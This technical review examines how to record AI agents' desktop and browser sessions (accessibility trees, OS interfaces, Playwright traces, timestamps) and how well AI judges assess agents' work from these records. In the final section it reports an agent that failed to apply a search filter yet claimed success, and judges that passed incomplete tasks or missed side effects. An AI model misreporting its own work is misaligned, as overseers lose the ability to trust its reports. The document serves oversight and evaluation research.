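*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent direct count of label mismatches. The researchers had AI coding agents build 90 websites from three sets of instructions, for a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal. A script then worked through each site's features while three automated tools checked the pages.

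Of the 90 sites, 36 broke the Label in Name rule, with an average of about nine faulty elements on each. In one case, a button that read "EpochHistory, in context" had the name "Go to course catalog". More sites, 58, broke the Name, Role, Value rule. On 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels. These rates suggest that sites built with AI still have many naming faults, but they don't describe the web as a whole because all the sites came from three sets of instructions.

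Large surveys provide less data on mismatches. Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name* lists the relevant check as experimental in axe-core, the testing engine used in HTTP Archive's survey. The survey's closest figure to a mismatch rate is the share of buttons that get their names from aria-label, which is 28% on desktop pages and 29% on mobile pages. Many of these could be icon buttons, which can reasonably be named this way, so the mismatch rate is probably much lower.

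The evidence on missing names is better. WebAIM tests the home pages of the million most popular websites every year. The table combines figures from WebAIM (2025) with the 2026 results as reported in Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026).

| Fault | Home pages affected, 2025 | Home pages affected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form field without a label | 48.2% | 51% |
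| Link without text | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Button without text | 29.6% | 30.6% |

A page counts as affected if it has even one fault, so these figures don't give the chance that a particular button lacks a name. HTTP Archive puts that chance at 9% on desktop pages and 11% on mobile pages. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per home page rose from 51 to 56.1 in a year. That total is a poor guide to the quality of accessibility trees, because more than half of the errors in 2025 were for low-contrast text, which doesn't affect names.

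HTTP Archive found that about 25% of form fields have no name in the accessibility tree and that another 25% or so take theirs from placeholder text, the grey hint inside an empty field. The hint disappears once the agent types, so the next screenshot may show "14 March" without indicating whether it is an arrival or a departure date, while the tree still has the field's name.

### What shortening a tree removes

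Developers shorten trees to save storage and reduce the text a model has to process. The shortened tree can mislead a reviewer even if every name was accurate.

One way to filter an accessibility tree is to drop entries. A filter that keeps only controls will remove plain text such as "Total: £412" or "Payment failed". A filter that removes table rows but keeps the buttons inside them can turn a customer list into a series of identical "Delete" buttons.

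Another method is to cut long names short. Suppose a page has two buttons, "Cancel subscription at the end of June" and "Cancel subscription and delete all files". With a limit of 20 characters, both become "Cancel subscription". The log would show that the agent pressed one of them, but the shortened name wouldn't show which.

The software may also cut off the whole tree after a certain length. If each table row takes 100 characters, a limit of 50,000 characters keeps at most 500 rows, so a page with 800 rows loses at least 300. An error message in the middle of the screen can be among the first things cut, because many sites add dialogs at the end of the DOM and use style rules to display them over the page.

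Truncation also makes it harder to compare trees from before and after an action. If a new banner adds 600 characters near the top of a tree already at its limit, the last 600 characters are cut. A program comparing the two trees could then report that the agent had deleted the last six rows of a table, although the page still contains them.

### Truncation warnings in AJ-Bench

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planned for some of these problems in *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark for AI judges that can investigate an agent's work as well as read about it. One part has 104 sessions in presentation, word-processing and spreadsheet programs. The researchers repeat the agent's actions on a fresh machine, and the judge then examines the final state through an accessibility tree, screenshots or both.

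If a tree is too long, the judge receives only the first part, with a marker that reads "[TRUNCATED_WARNING]". The researchers instruct the judge to look for the marker and not to assume anything about the missing content. The judge should instead interact with the program or look at earlier steps of the session.

The researchers also warn that the tree may contain a program's internal names for objects. If a user asks an agent to insert "logo.png", for example, the tree might list the image as "Picture 3". A judge that searched for the file name would wrongly mark the image as missing, so they tell the judge to check the object's location and the agent's actions as well.

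These precautions work because the judge can examine the live program. A reviewer who has only a stored tree can learn from a warning that the evidence is incomplete, but can't scroll down to find the rest. The recorder should save the full tree as well as the shortened version the agent received. If storage limits rule out a full tree, the recorder should at least note which filters it applied and how much it removed.

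### What the tree adds to a screenshot

Despite these faults, accessibility trees can help reviewers check an agent's work because they record roles, values and states as well as names. Those details can show what a screenshot leaves unclear, such as which of two tabs, one dark and one light, is selected.

In one AJ-Bench session, a user asked an agent to move an image to the right side of a slide. The accessibility tree named the image "Picture 3", which did not identify its contents, but the tree also gave precise coordinates that showed the image had moved. Its horizontal position was 364 pixels in the first tree and 930 in the final one. The slide ran from 273 to 1,396, so its centre was at about 834. The judge concluded that the whole image was now to the right of the centre and passed the session.

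The tree is most reliable for standard HTML controls, because the browser maintains their roles and states. It is less reliable for custom controls, where both depend on the developer. WebAIM found in 2025 that 35% of menus built with ARIA lacked necessary markup or behaviour. For a custom menu or switch, a reviewer should check the state in the tree against a screenshot or what the page did next.

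## Can operating-system accessibility interfaces supply the record for desktop applications?

Desktop programs have no DOM, so a structured record of an agent's work in a file manager or spreadsheet usually has to come from the operating system's accessibility interface. Windows, macOS and Linux each have one, and a recorder can use it to read the controls of other applications. But each application supplies its own part of the accessibility tree, and many supply little or nothing.

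### UI Automation on Windows

Windows applications expose their controls through pieces of software called providers. A recorder sends its requests to a core Windows service, which passes them to the providers, according to Microsoft's *UI Automation Clients Overview*.

The desktop is the root of the tree. The recorder can search below any window for elements that meet a condition, such as being enabled. It can also walk through the tree element by element, but Microsoft's *Obtaining UI Automation Elements* warns that this is resource-intensive. It can look up the element at a screen position or the one with keyboard focus. To follow changes in part of the tree, the recorder subscribes to events such as focus moves, changed values, and elements appearing or disappearing.

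A recorder without special privileges can read ordinary applications, but not those that run with administrator rights. According to Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*, a program can read those only if its developer signs it and sets a flag called UIAccess, and an administrator installs it in a protected folder and starts it. Microsoft reserves the flag for assistive software, and a recorder for auditing agents is not assistive software.

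This restriction matters most when an agent tries to do something that needs administrator rights. Windows then displays a consent dialog that ordinary programs cannot read. Screen capture inside Windows usually misses it too, because by default Windows shows the dialog on a separate, secured desktop. If the agent works in a virtual machine, recording the machine's display from outside captures the dialog.

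### The AX API on macOS

On macOS, each application has its own accessibility tree, and a recorder reads an element's attributes, such as role, value, position and children. TeamDev's *AXUIElement*, the documentation for a Java version of the interface, describes a system-wide object that finds the focused element in whichever application is active. The same object can find the element at a given screen position, using the front window if two overlap there.

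A recorder tracks changes through observers, each of which covers one running application. The recorder therefore has to attach a new observer whenever the agent opens a program, and it can miss changes that happen before it attaches the observer.

The user has to grant the recorder accessibility permission in the system's privacy settings. This permission lets a program operate other applications as well as read them, so the recorder could change the session it is recording. Screenshots need a separate permission.

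### AT-SPI on Linux

On Linux, the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface (AT-SPI) has a registry of running applications. A recorder connects to the registry, gets the desktop object and requests its children, then their children. It can also register for keystrokes and for changes to text, focus and state. Linux desktops generally have no equivalent of the macOS accessibility permission, so most programs in the user's session can connect unless a sandbox blocks them.

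Finding the element at a point takes more work on Linux than on the other two systems. According to an answer in *Widget under the cursor*, a discussion on the GNOME desktop's forum, the lookup returns only a direct child of the element it starts from. The recorder therefore has to start from the right window and repeat the lookup until it finds no further child. Coordinates can be relative to the screen, the window or the parent element, so the recorder has to log which one it used. Under Wayland, the newer Linux display system, applications normally don't know where their windows are on the screen, so the recorder has to get the window's position another way.

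### Renaming a file

Suppose an agent renames "draft.docx" to "final.docx" in Windows File Explorer. A recorder built on UI Automation might produce this simplified log, with times in seconds:

```
10.00  lookup   (420, 310) is list item "draft.docx"
10.02  command  click (420, 310)
10.05  event    "draft.docx" selected
10.60  command  press F2
10.66  event    focus on edit box, value "draft.docx"
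11.30  command  type "final"
11.34  event    edit box value is "final.docx"
11.90  command  press Enter
11.97  event    edit box removed
12.02  event    list item name is "final.docx"
```

The agent typed only "final", and the log shows the file kept its extension. It also shows which file the agent selected, which could be hard to read in a small screenshot of a crowded folder. These are good signs that the rename worked, but they describe File Explorer's window, so the reviewer needs the folder's contents to confirm what is on the disk.

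Looking up the element at a screen point has the same timing problem as a query in a browser, and Microsoft's *IUIAutomation::ElementFromPoint* describes an error that Windows returns when the element no longer exists. An event would be better evidence. UI Automation has one for when a button is activated, but software can trigger the same event by activating the button without the mouse.

The lookup can also return the wrong element. With Active Accessibility, the older Windows interface, it can return a control that another window covers, according to Microsoft's *Navigation Through Hit Testing and Screen Location*.

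A spreadsheet edit can leave both the accessibility tree and the visible cells unchanged. Suppose a cell contains 120 and the agent replaces that number with the formula =A4*2, where A4 is 60. The cell still displays 120. If the application exposes only the displayed value, the tree does not change, and the application may not send an accessibility event. To see the change, a reviewer would need the action log, the contents of the formula bar or the saved file.

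### Applications that expose little or nothing

Microsoft and Apple supply the accessibility code for their standard controls. Developers who draw their own controls have to write this code themselves, as Microsoft's *UI Automation Providers Overview* explains for Windows, but many don't. Games usually draw the whole scene as graphics, so the accessibility tree may contain only the window. A remote desktop is similar, because the local program receives a picture of another computer's screen. The other computer has its own tree, but the recorder has to run there to read it.

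Some applications, including Chrome and desktop applications built with Electron (a framework based on Chromium), build an accessibility tree only when they detect a program that uses it. A recorder's first snapshot can therefore be almost empty even though a later one is detailed. The recorder should request the tree before the agent starts work and check that the application has provided it.

*Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk et al., 2025) measured how common these gaps are on macOS, using 99 popular free applications and a random sample of 452 others. The researchers drew the boxes from each application's accessibility tree over its window and judged by eye how well they matched.

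| Tree | Popular applications | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 36.4% | 29.4% |
| Partial | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| None | 17.7% | 32.7% |

A full tree contained every element on the screen, with correct positions and sensible groups. The "None" category includes applications whose trees listed only the buttons to close, minimise and enlarge the window.

These figures are the best available guide to coverage on macOS, but they don't directly measure the share of applications a reviewer can follow. A tree with poor grouping counts as partial, although a reviewer may not need the groups. The study also ignored the elements' descriptions, so a "full" tree can still have unnamed buttons. Windows and Linux use different interfaces and run different applications, so their rates could be higher or lower.

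Partial trees can also be misleading. Muryn and colleagues found pop-ups that stayed in the tree after disappearing from the screen. A reviewer reading the tree could conclude that the agent had ignored a warning that was no longer there. Muryn and colleagues also found elements whose positions in the tree did not match the screen, which can cause a recorder to attach the wrong name to a click.

### Slow reads and unreliable events

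Muryn and colleagues counted an average of 192 elements on a macOS screen, compared with about 22 on a phone. On Windows, a recorder that doesn't use caching has to make a separate call to another process for every property of every element. Reading seven properties of 192 elements would take 1,344 calls. At one millisecond per call, the read would last about 1.3 seconds. If the window changed during that time, the saved tree could combine elements from different moments.

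Caching reduces the number of calls by letting the recorder fetch an element and a chosen set of properties together. The recorder can also read only the window in use. Searching everything below the desktop can run through thousands of items and crash the program, according to Microsoft's *IUIAutomation::GetRootElement Method*. However, a tree of one window leaves out notifications and dialogs from other programs.

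Frequent reads can also slow down the application itself. According to Microsoft's *Using a Custom AutomationPeer in Cases of UIA Related Performance Degradation* (2013), the applications most at risk expose thousands of elements, for example through a large table, sometimes without their developers realising it.

Subscribing to events avoids most of these reads, but the events don't cover every change. Microsoft's *Subscribing to UI Automation Events* warns that some standard Windows controls don't raise an event for every changed property. On macOS, custom controls have to send their own notifications, according to Apple's *Accessibility Functions*, and a developer may leave them out.

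A log can also contain events for changes that never happened. In an example from Microsoft's *UI Automation Events Overview*, a user moves to a text field and clicks a button to update it. Windows raises a "text changed" event even if the text stays the same. The recorder should therefore read the field again after each event and store the value. But if the field changes twice before the recorder reads it, both log entries will contain the second value.

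### How agent researchers record desktops

Researchers who build and test desktop agents have met the same problems, and each project filters or repairs the trees in its own way.

*OSWorld* (2024), a widely used benchmark for desktop agents, reads accessibility trees through AT-SPI on Ubuntu and UI Automation on Windows, using a Python library for each. It converts both trees to XML so that software can process them the same way. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how efficiently agents complete the OSWorld tasks, notes that these trees, like those of web pages, include elements that are not visible.

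In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that records people at their own computers to produce training data for agents. It saves screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and accessibility trees, and a browser plug-in saves the HTML of web pages. They collected 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu.

A typical task produced thousands of low-level events, such as small mouse movements. The software merges these into an average of 18.6 steps per task, combining single key presses into strings of text and wheel movements into scrolls. It then pairs each step with a video frame from before the action. For a click, it uses a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the button would reveal the target to a model in training. But a reviewer needs a frame from as close to the click as possible, so using this method for review requires keeping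 the original video.

The tool also labels each click with text from the element that the person most likely clicked. When the tree or HTML has too little text, a GPT model predicts what the element was. These labels help reviewers check a recording, but reviewers need to know which ones are predictions. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained on the data take only screenshots as input, so the trees served mainly to prepare and check the recordings.

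*UFO2* (2025) describes Microsoft's research system for Windows agents, which uses OmniParser, a model that finds controls in screenshots, to fill gaps in the accessibility tree. The system first collects controls from UI Automation that meet conditions such as being visible and enabled. It then adds the controls OmniParser found, except those whose boxes overlap the box of a control already collected by more than 10%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

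This rule can list one button twice. Suppose UI Automation returns a 200×40-pixel button, and OmniParser detects only the 24×24 icon on it. The overlap is 576 / 8,000, or 7.2%, so the system keeps the icon as a separate control. Keeping only enabled controls is also a poor choice for a reviewer's record, because a greyed-out "Save" button may be why a task failed.

*ScaleCUA* (2025), another project that collects training data, uses OmniParser on macOS because even Apple's System Settings draws some controls that are missing from the accessibility tree. Its software reads only the active window and keeps only interactive elements. It multiplies every position by the screen's scale factor because the tree and the screenshot use different units.

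Muryn and colleagues go further and generate a whole accessibility tree from one screenshot. Their system scored 77% on F1, which combines the share of its output that was correct with the share of the real tree it found. A generated tree can be much better for an agent than no tree, but it gives a reviewer no independent evidence, because the model derived it from the screenshot. A recorder that combines operating-system elements with model-generated ones should store the source of each.

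### Windows Steps Recorder

Windows already has a simple tool, Steps Recorder, that takes a screenshot at each click and writes a sentence describing the click. Microsoft's guide gives this example: "user left-click on Text Editor (edit) in Untitled - Notepad." The sentence contains the element's name, its type and the window's title, so a reviewer can search a session for every click on "Delete".

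The tool would need changes to be useful for agents. It doesn't save typed text, and by default it keeps only the last 25 screenshots. If an agent clicks 30 times, the first five images are lost.

Microsoft stopped developing Steps Recorder in November 2023. In 2026, Microsoft's *Deprecated features* still listed it for removal in "a future release" of Windows. In the Windows forum thread *25H2 Steps Recorder*, cereberus reported that it was still available in Windows 11 version 25H2. Version 26H2 has since come out, so anyone planning to use the tool would need to check that their version still includes it. Microsoft's recommended replacements, such as Snipping Tool, record the screen without naming the interface elements.

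### When to record the tree

If an agent can open any program on a desktop, reviewers need a pixel record of its sessions, because some programs may not have a usable accessibility tree. For games, remote desktops seen from the local machine and many custom-drawn applications, pixels and the action log may be the only records available.

As on web pages, the accessibility tree adds most where an application uses standard controls, as many forms, file managers and settings windows do. A company whose agents use the same few applications every day can test each one in advance by comparing the tree with a screenshot, then making known edits and counting how many produce the right events.

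Where full trees are too slow, a recorder can still help a reviewer by saving only the element under the pointer just before each click and the contents of the focused field before and after the agent types. Both steps take only a few calls on Windows and macOS. If the pointer lookup returns nothing more specific than the window, the recorder should store that result too, so the reviewer knows to rely on the video for that click.

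## How do combined traces join page structure, screenshots and network logs?

A combined trace of a browser session can hold page structure, screenshots, actions and network traffic in one recording. A reviewer can check one kind of evidence against another if the recorder stored enough information to match them. Playwright's trace is a well-documented example. Microsoft designed it for debugging automated website tests, but an agent that uses Playwright's server can start and stop a trace itself.

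### The files in a Playwright trace

A trace is normally a ZIP archive. Renken (2026), in *Reading Playwright Traces When Browser Automation Fails*, lists the contents of one from a real run:

- a ".trace" file with one event per line, including actions, console messages and errors in the page's scripts
- a ".network" file with the browser's requests and the servers' responses, in a format much like HAR
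- a ".stacks" file that links each action to the line of code that issued it
- a "resources" folder, which in this run held 276 screenshots, 40 DOM snapshots and 42 other files

The events refer to files in the resources folder instead of containing them. Playwright names many of these files by their SHA-1 hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so ten snapshots that use the same stylesheet can all point to one stored copy. Playwright also avoids storing an unchanged page twice. In a Microsoft test, the second snapshot of such a page contains only a reference to the first.

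Playwright's trace screenshots come from a screencast, so they continue between actions, but it takes DOM snapshots only around actions. If a warning appears and disappears while the agent is choosing its next step, only the screenshots can show it, whereas rrweb would have recorded the change to the DOM. The screenshots may be too small for fine print. In 2023, Playwright requested trace frames of 800×600 pixels, according to code changed in *fix(trace): do not allow after w/o before* (pavelfeldman, 2023).

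Developers can turn off parts of the trace, but according to Playwright's *Tracing* reference, a single "snapshots" option controls both the DOM snapshots and the network log, so turning it off to save space loses both. By default, Playwright builds the archive when tracing stops. Since version 1.59, it can also write the files as the session runs, so a reviewer has a better chance of recovering something after a crash.

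### Following one click

Playwright's *Tracing* guide for agents gives an example of a failed checkout. The agent fills in a name, address and postcode, then clicks a button, and the page shows "Payment processing failed". The simplified events below show how a trace could store that click. The identifiers, position and times (in milliseconds) are invented.

```
{"type": "before", "callId": "call@21", "startTime": 8200,
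  "method": "click", "beforeSnapshot": "before@call@21"}

{"type": "input", "callId": "call@21",
  "point": {"x": 640, "y": 512},
  "inputSnapshot": "input@call@21"}

{"type": "after", "callId": "call@21", "endTime": 8310,
  "afterSnapshot": "after@call@21"}
```

Software that reads the trace joins the three events by their shared "callId", as Microsoft does in its own test code. When a reviewer selects the click, Playwright's *Trace viewer* offers several views of it:

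1. The "Before" snapshot shows the page when the software called the action.
2. The "Action" snapshot shows the page at the moment of input, with the target element highlighted and a mark at the click position.
3. The "After" snapshot shows the page once the action has finished.
4. A film strip shows the screenshots from around the same time.
5. The action's log lists what Playwright did before clicking, such as scrolling to the button and waiting for it to stop moving.
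6. The console and network panels can show only the entries from during the action.

The "Before" snapshot is not necessarily what the agent saw, because Playwright takes it at the end of the observation-action gap.

In October 2024, Dmitry Gozman changed Playwright to mark elements when it looks them up, not just before the input (Simon Knott, Dmitry Gozman and other developers, *Commit Graph*). The viewer's highlight is therefore good evidence of which element Playwright was aiming at, but the target of the browser's click event is better evidence of which element received the click.

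The "After" snapshot can be taken before the page shows the result of an action. If the server takes 1.1 seconds to reject the payment, the snapshot at 8,310 milliseconds still shows the form. The error message appears only in later screenshots and in the "Before" snapshot of the agent's next action.

### How the viewer rebuilds the page

The viewer displays each DOM snapshot as a page, using the stylesheets and images that Playwright saved from the network. This largely avoids the problem of an rrweb replay loading the current versions of these files, which may have changed since the session, but the viewer has to match the saved files to the snapshots.

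A page may request the same address more than once. For example, if it reloads before its stylesheet has arrived, the browser cancels the first request and sends another. According to Playwright's *fix(trace viewer): prefer latest resource with the same url*, the viewer used to pick the cancelled copy in this case. It now picks the latest match, because the page most likely used that one. Playwright's *chore(tracing): look up snapshot resources only in the same context* stops the viewer from using files from a different browser context, which is a separate profile with its own cookies. Otherwise, a session with two logged-in users could show one user's page with the other's images.

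In 2024, Knott described Playwright's DOM snapshots as "best-effort" and said Playwright could not guarantee that they matched what the browser showed. He therefore added a setting that displays a screenshot instead. The viewer can also copy the contents of a canvas from a screenshot into the DOM snapshot. It locates the canvas using positions stored as fractions of the window's size (Figueira, 2024, *feat(trace-viewer): render iframe canvas in trace viewer*). For example, a canvas whose left edge is at 0.25 starts 200 pixels from the left of an 800-pixel-wide screenshot.

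The combined view can mix two moments, because the viewer uses the screenshot taken closest in time to the page snapshot. If an agent clicks on a moving map, the view may show the buttons around the map at the instant of the click but the map slightly earlier or later. For a click on a canvas, a reviewer should check the original screenshots and their timestamps.

### What the network log adds

In the checkout example, the page shows only that the payment failed. The browser's console shows that a POST request to "/api/payment" returned status 422 with the message "Card number required". The form reached the server, which rejected it because of missing data. A reviewer with only the screenshots might have blamed the payment company. The network log can add the rest of the exchange, including the data the browser sent.

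The log can also show that a form was never sent. If the agent clicks "Submit" and no request follows, the page's own validation may have stopped it, or the button may not have worked. But a missing request is good evidence only if the log covers every channel the page could have used to send data. Some pages use a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions. Playwright's HAR files did not include those messages until June 2026, when *feat(har): include WebSocket in .har* (dcrousso, 2026) added them. In an older file, an agent's chat message could be missing even though the page had sent it.

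Playwright can be set to leave the contents of responses out of a HAR file, so a reviewer may see that the server replied but not which error it gave. Its "minimal" mode also leaves out timing, which makes the file of little use for matching requests to actions. Even a complete log shows only the server's reply, and a success code does not prove that the server stored the data, as the planted faults in the study by Yin and colleagues showed.

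Most pages have some failed requests that do no lasting harm, so a failed request may have nothing to do with the agent's problem. Renken advises comparing the times of failed requests with the time of the agent's failure. He also looks for errors in the page's scripts, which the automation software's log normally lacks. In one of his traces, a form's script failed because the browser had denied it access to cookies, so a field never appeared. The automation software's error would have been something like "element not found", which could make a reviewer think the agent had looked in the wrong place.

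### Recordings from AgentCore and Cloudflare

The cloud browser in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, can record more kinds of events than Cloudflare's Browser Run. The table compares both with a Playwright trace.

| | Playwright trace | AgentCore | Browser Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | Snapshots around each action | DOM changes throughout | rrweb events throughout |
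| Screenshots | Yes, if turned on | None listed | No |
| Actions | Playwright's commands | Clicks, scrolls and form entries | Mouse and keyboard events |
| Console messages | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Network traffic | Yes, with snapshots on | Yes | Yes, with HAR export |
| CDP events | None listed | Yes | None listed |
| Files | One archive or live files | Compressed batches | One event list and one network log per tab |

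According to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*, AgentCore uploads the recording to the customer's storage in numbered batches as the session runs. Each batch is a compressed file with one JSON record per line. The viewer lists the pages visited, and a reviewer can select an action to jump to that moment. The playback panel, which AWS calls a video player, probably shows a DOM replay, because AWS lists DOM changes but no images among the data collected. If so, the playback has gaps like those of rrweb.

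The CDP events include each command's parameters and result, which could show the coordinates the agent's software sent. AgentCore also lets a person take control of a running browser and hand it back. AWS does not list these handovers among the data it collects, so the operator should log them separately. Otherwise a reviewer could blame the agent for a click a person made.

Cloudflare joins rrweb events to network logs through a target ID, which usually identifies a tab. A developer gets the rrweb events for each target and uses the same ID to request its network log. Cloudflare does not describe a link between a particular click and a particular request, so the reviewer has to match those by time. Recording stops at two hours, which leaves out the end of any longer session.

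None of these recordings contains the model's reasoning by default. Laminar, which sells monitoring tools for agents, adds it by recording the browser alongside "spans". A span is a record of one operation, such as a model or tool call, with a start and an end. According to Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents*, moving through the recording also moves through the spans, so a reviewer can pause when the agent clicks "Delete" and open the model call that led to it.

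### How research datasets pair their streams

WebChain, a dataset of recorded web sessions, stores snapshots before and after each action. A reviewer can read each step without replaying the earlier ones, but can miss what happened between actions. TEC, another dataset, pairs an rrweb copy of the page with interaction events. This can preserve the changes between actions, but the reviewer then needs an accurate replay to see the page.

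The annotators for MolmoWeb, a web agent project, had trouble aligning screenshots with DOM events. Any recorder that combines the two can have this problem, because the browser changes the DOM before it draws the result, and the software that saves each may add more delay.

### Why the times do not match

A computer has more than one clock. The wall clock gives the date and time, but it can jump when the computer corrects it. A monotonic clock only moves forward, so it is better for measuring intervals, but its zero point is arbitrary. In *what does requesttime number mean in chrome devtools* (Frenky), Chrome reported a request time of 13,133,423 seconds, or about 152 days. Software that treated this number as a wall-clock time, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, would place the request in June 1970.

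Browser source code quoted in reply to Frenky explains that the browser records the wall time once, when it starts to load the page, and measures everything else with the monotonic clock. If W₀ is the wall time at monotonic time t₀, an event at monotonic time t happened at:

W = W₀ + (t − t₀)

For Chrome and WebKit, Playwright bases the timestamps of the new WebSocket entries in its HAR files on times supplied by the browser. Firefox does not supply these times, so Playwright uses its own clock when it processes each message. Any delay between the browser and Playwright therefore makes the message look later than it was.

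Separate programs on the same computer can also measure time from different starting points. A change to Playwright aligns their clocks by passing one program's starting time to the others. If a second program starts 1.8 seconds after the first, an event 0.5 seconds into the second program's run is recorded at 2.3 seconds.

A cloud browser runs on a different machine from the agent's software, so their wall clocks may disagree. The software can estimate the difference by asking the browser for its time. If the software sends the request at s and receives the answer at r, and the browser's clock read m, then:

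offset ≈ m − (s + r) / 2

The error is at most half of r − s. Suppose s is 5.000 seconds, r is 5.080 and m is 7.340. The browser's clock is then 2.300 seconds ahead, give or take 0.040. If a click and a video frame are 0.020 seconds apart after this correction, a reviewer cannot tell which came first.

Even with correct clocks, the streams may not line up, because recorders capture them independently. Knott found that a very short Playwright recording could finish before the screencast had produced any image. Network entries can also be out of order. According to *cherry-pick(microsoft#24145): fix(snapshots): match resources by method*, Playwright writes them in the order it retrieved the response bodies. In the checkout example, an icon requested after the payment could appear before the payment in the file because the icon arrived sooner. The viewer sorts the entries by time, and a reviewer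 who reads the file directly has to do the same.

The invented click runs from 8,200 to 8,310 milliseconds, so it could span several screenshots. If the page waits 300 milliseconds before sending the payment request, the request starts after the click has ended, and the viewer's filter for that action would leave it out. The filter would also include any unrelated advertisement request made during the click. A reviewer should therefore also check the period up to the next action.

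Some traces contain times that nobody measured. Version 0.4.0 of ferridriver, a testing tool that writes files for Playwright's viewer, gives every step the same end time and calculates the start by subtracting the step's duration. The file opens normally, but its timeline is wrong. For example, if a one-second click comes before a three-second wait, the wait appears to start two seconds before the click.

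### The minimum needed to line up the streams

A shared identifier joins records more reliably than a matching time, because it still works when the clocks disagree. Without identifiers, a viewer can show actions incorrectly. In 2024, Playwright's developers fixed a fault in which the viewer merged separate actions because it lacked the data to tell them apart, so two clicks could have appeared as one.

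Every entry needs a session ID. Beyond that, a reviewer needs at least the following:

| Entry | Identifiers | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Step number | Observation captured, response received |
| Action | Action ID, step number, tab and frame | Call started, input sent, call ended |
| DOM snapshot or change | Tab, frame and page load, with the action ID if there is one | Captured |
| Screenshot or video frame | Tab or display | Presented by the browser, or captured from the display |
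| Network request | Request ID, tab and frame | Request started, response finished |

Each page load needs its own identifier because a tab can keep the same ID when the agent moves to another page. Without a separate identifier, software might apply a change from the new page to the old one or match a request to the wrong form.

The recording should also state which clock each stream uses and include a pair of wall-clock and monotonic readings from each machine. In a long session, the software should measure the offset between the machines' clocks at the start and the end. If the offset grows from 2.300 to 2.420 seconds over an hour, a reviewer can estimate 2.360 seconds at the halfway point, assuming the clocks drifted apart steadily.

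## Which records lead reviewers to correct judgments?

A combined trace lets a reviewer check one record against another, but it also gives them more to read. Most experiments on whether this improves judgments use an AI model, called a judge, as the reviewer. Researchers give the judge part of a session's record, ask whether the agent completed the task, and compare its answer with a label from a person or an automatic check. In these experiments, adding accessibility trees to screenshots did little to improve accuracy, while reading the data an application had stored helped much more.

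### A screenshot, a tree or both

Lù and colleagues collected the 1,302 sessions in AgentRewardBench from agents built on four models. Experts labelled each session for success, unwanted side effects and repeated actions that made no progress. When a second expert labelled some of the sessions, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so even an excellent judge might not score much higher.

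In one test, GPT-4o mini judged sessions from the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the final screenshot, the final accessibility tree, both or neither. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's positive answers that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases it found.

| Page record | Success: precision | Success: recall | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
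| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 7.2% | 76.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 6.5% | 31.9% |

The judge passed the smallest share of failed sessions when it had only the screenshot, and recognised the most successes when it had only the tree. When it had both, its results fell in between. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted the judge. But they give no margins of error, so the 2.4-point drop in precision from adding the tree to the screenshot could be due to chance.

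The three other models that judged from either record also had higher recall with the tree, by 2.8 to 5.3 points, which makes the tree's advantage in recall more convincing. Their precision differed by less than two points between the records, and not always in the same direction. Even on VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, three of the four judges had higher precision with the tree.

About 93 of every 100 sessions that GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects had none, and when given a screenshot, it missed more than two-thirds of the real side effects. A reviewer could not rely on it to find unrequested purchases. The final screenshot or accessibility tree may also show no trace of a purchase the agent made halfway through the session.

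All the judges in this study are now old models, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would be wrong. The experts' labels may also contain errors. Microsoft researchers later rechecked 30 sessions labeled successful and disagreed with 8, although they used their own definition of success.

### Judges that believe the agent

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer models as judges on 1,019 sessions from websites, phones and desktops. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human labels on 89.7% of all sessions and 69.7% of a subset of 284 hard ones. About 70% of the hard sessions were failures, so a judge that labelled every one a failure would have scored about the same on them.

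The researchers then changed what the judges received. Using the last three screenshots instead of five, or the first and the last two, changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6% to 9%. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

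The action log therefore helped these judges more than small changes in the number of screenshots did. It helped most on websites, where the log contains typed text that may not appear in the last few screenshots.

The agent's text can also mislead a judge. Lù and colleagues describe a session in which the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the session. Passing an incomplete task was the most common error for every model tested as a judge.

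### Judging from frames alone

One way to avoid this problem is to withhold the agent's text from the judge. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called ExeVRM that receives only the user's instruction and a "video" made up of one screenshot taken after each action.

The larger version of ExeVRM judged 84.7% of 789 test cases correctly, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro, 75.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. Song and colleagues trained it from an open model that scored 67.7%, so training added 17 points with the same type of record.

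ExeVRM did less well on sessions that agents had carried out on Ubuntu, scoring 82.5% against 85.1% for Seed-2.0 Pro and 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these sessions covered only ten tasks. In the rest of the test, many of the failures were successful sessions that the researchers had paired with a different instruction. Such mismatches may be easier to detect than an agent's failure to save a file.

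Higher resolution appeared to help. When Song and colleagues raised the frame height from 360 to 720 pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.7% and its recall from 80.5% to 87.7%. A smaller version of the judge gained only 0.8 percentage points in accuracy. The test does not isolate the effect of resolution, because the researchers also removed plain areas and parts unchanged since an earlier frame to fit the larger frames into memory. A benefit from resolution is still plausible, because a task's success can depend on a few small characters.

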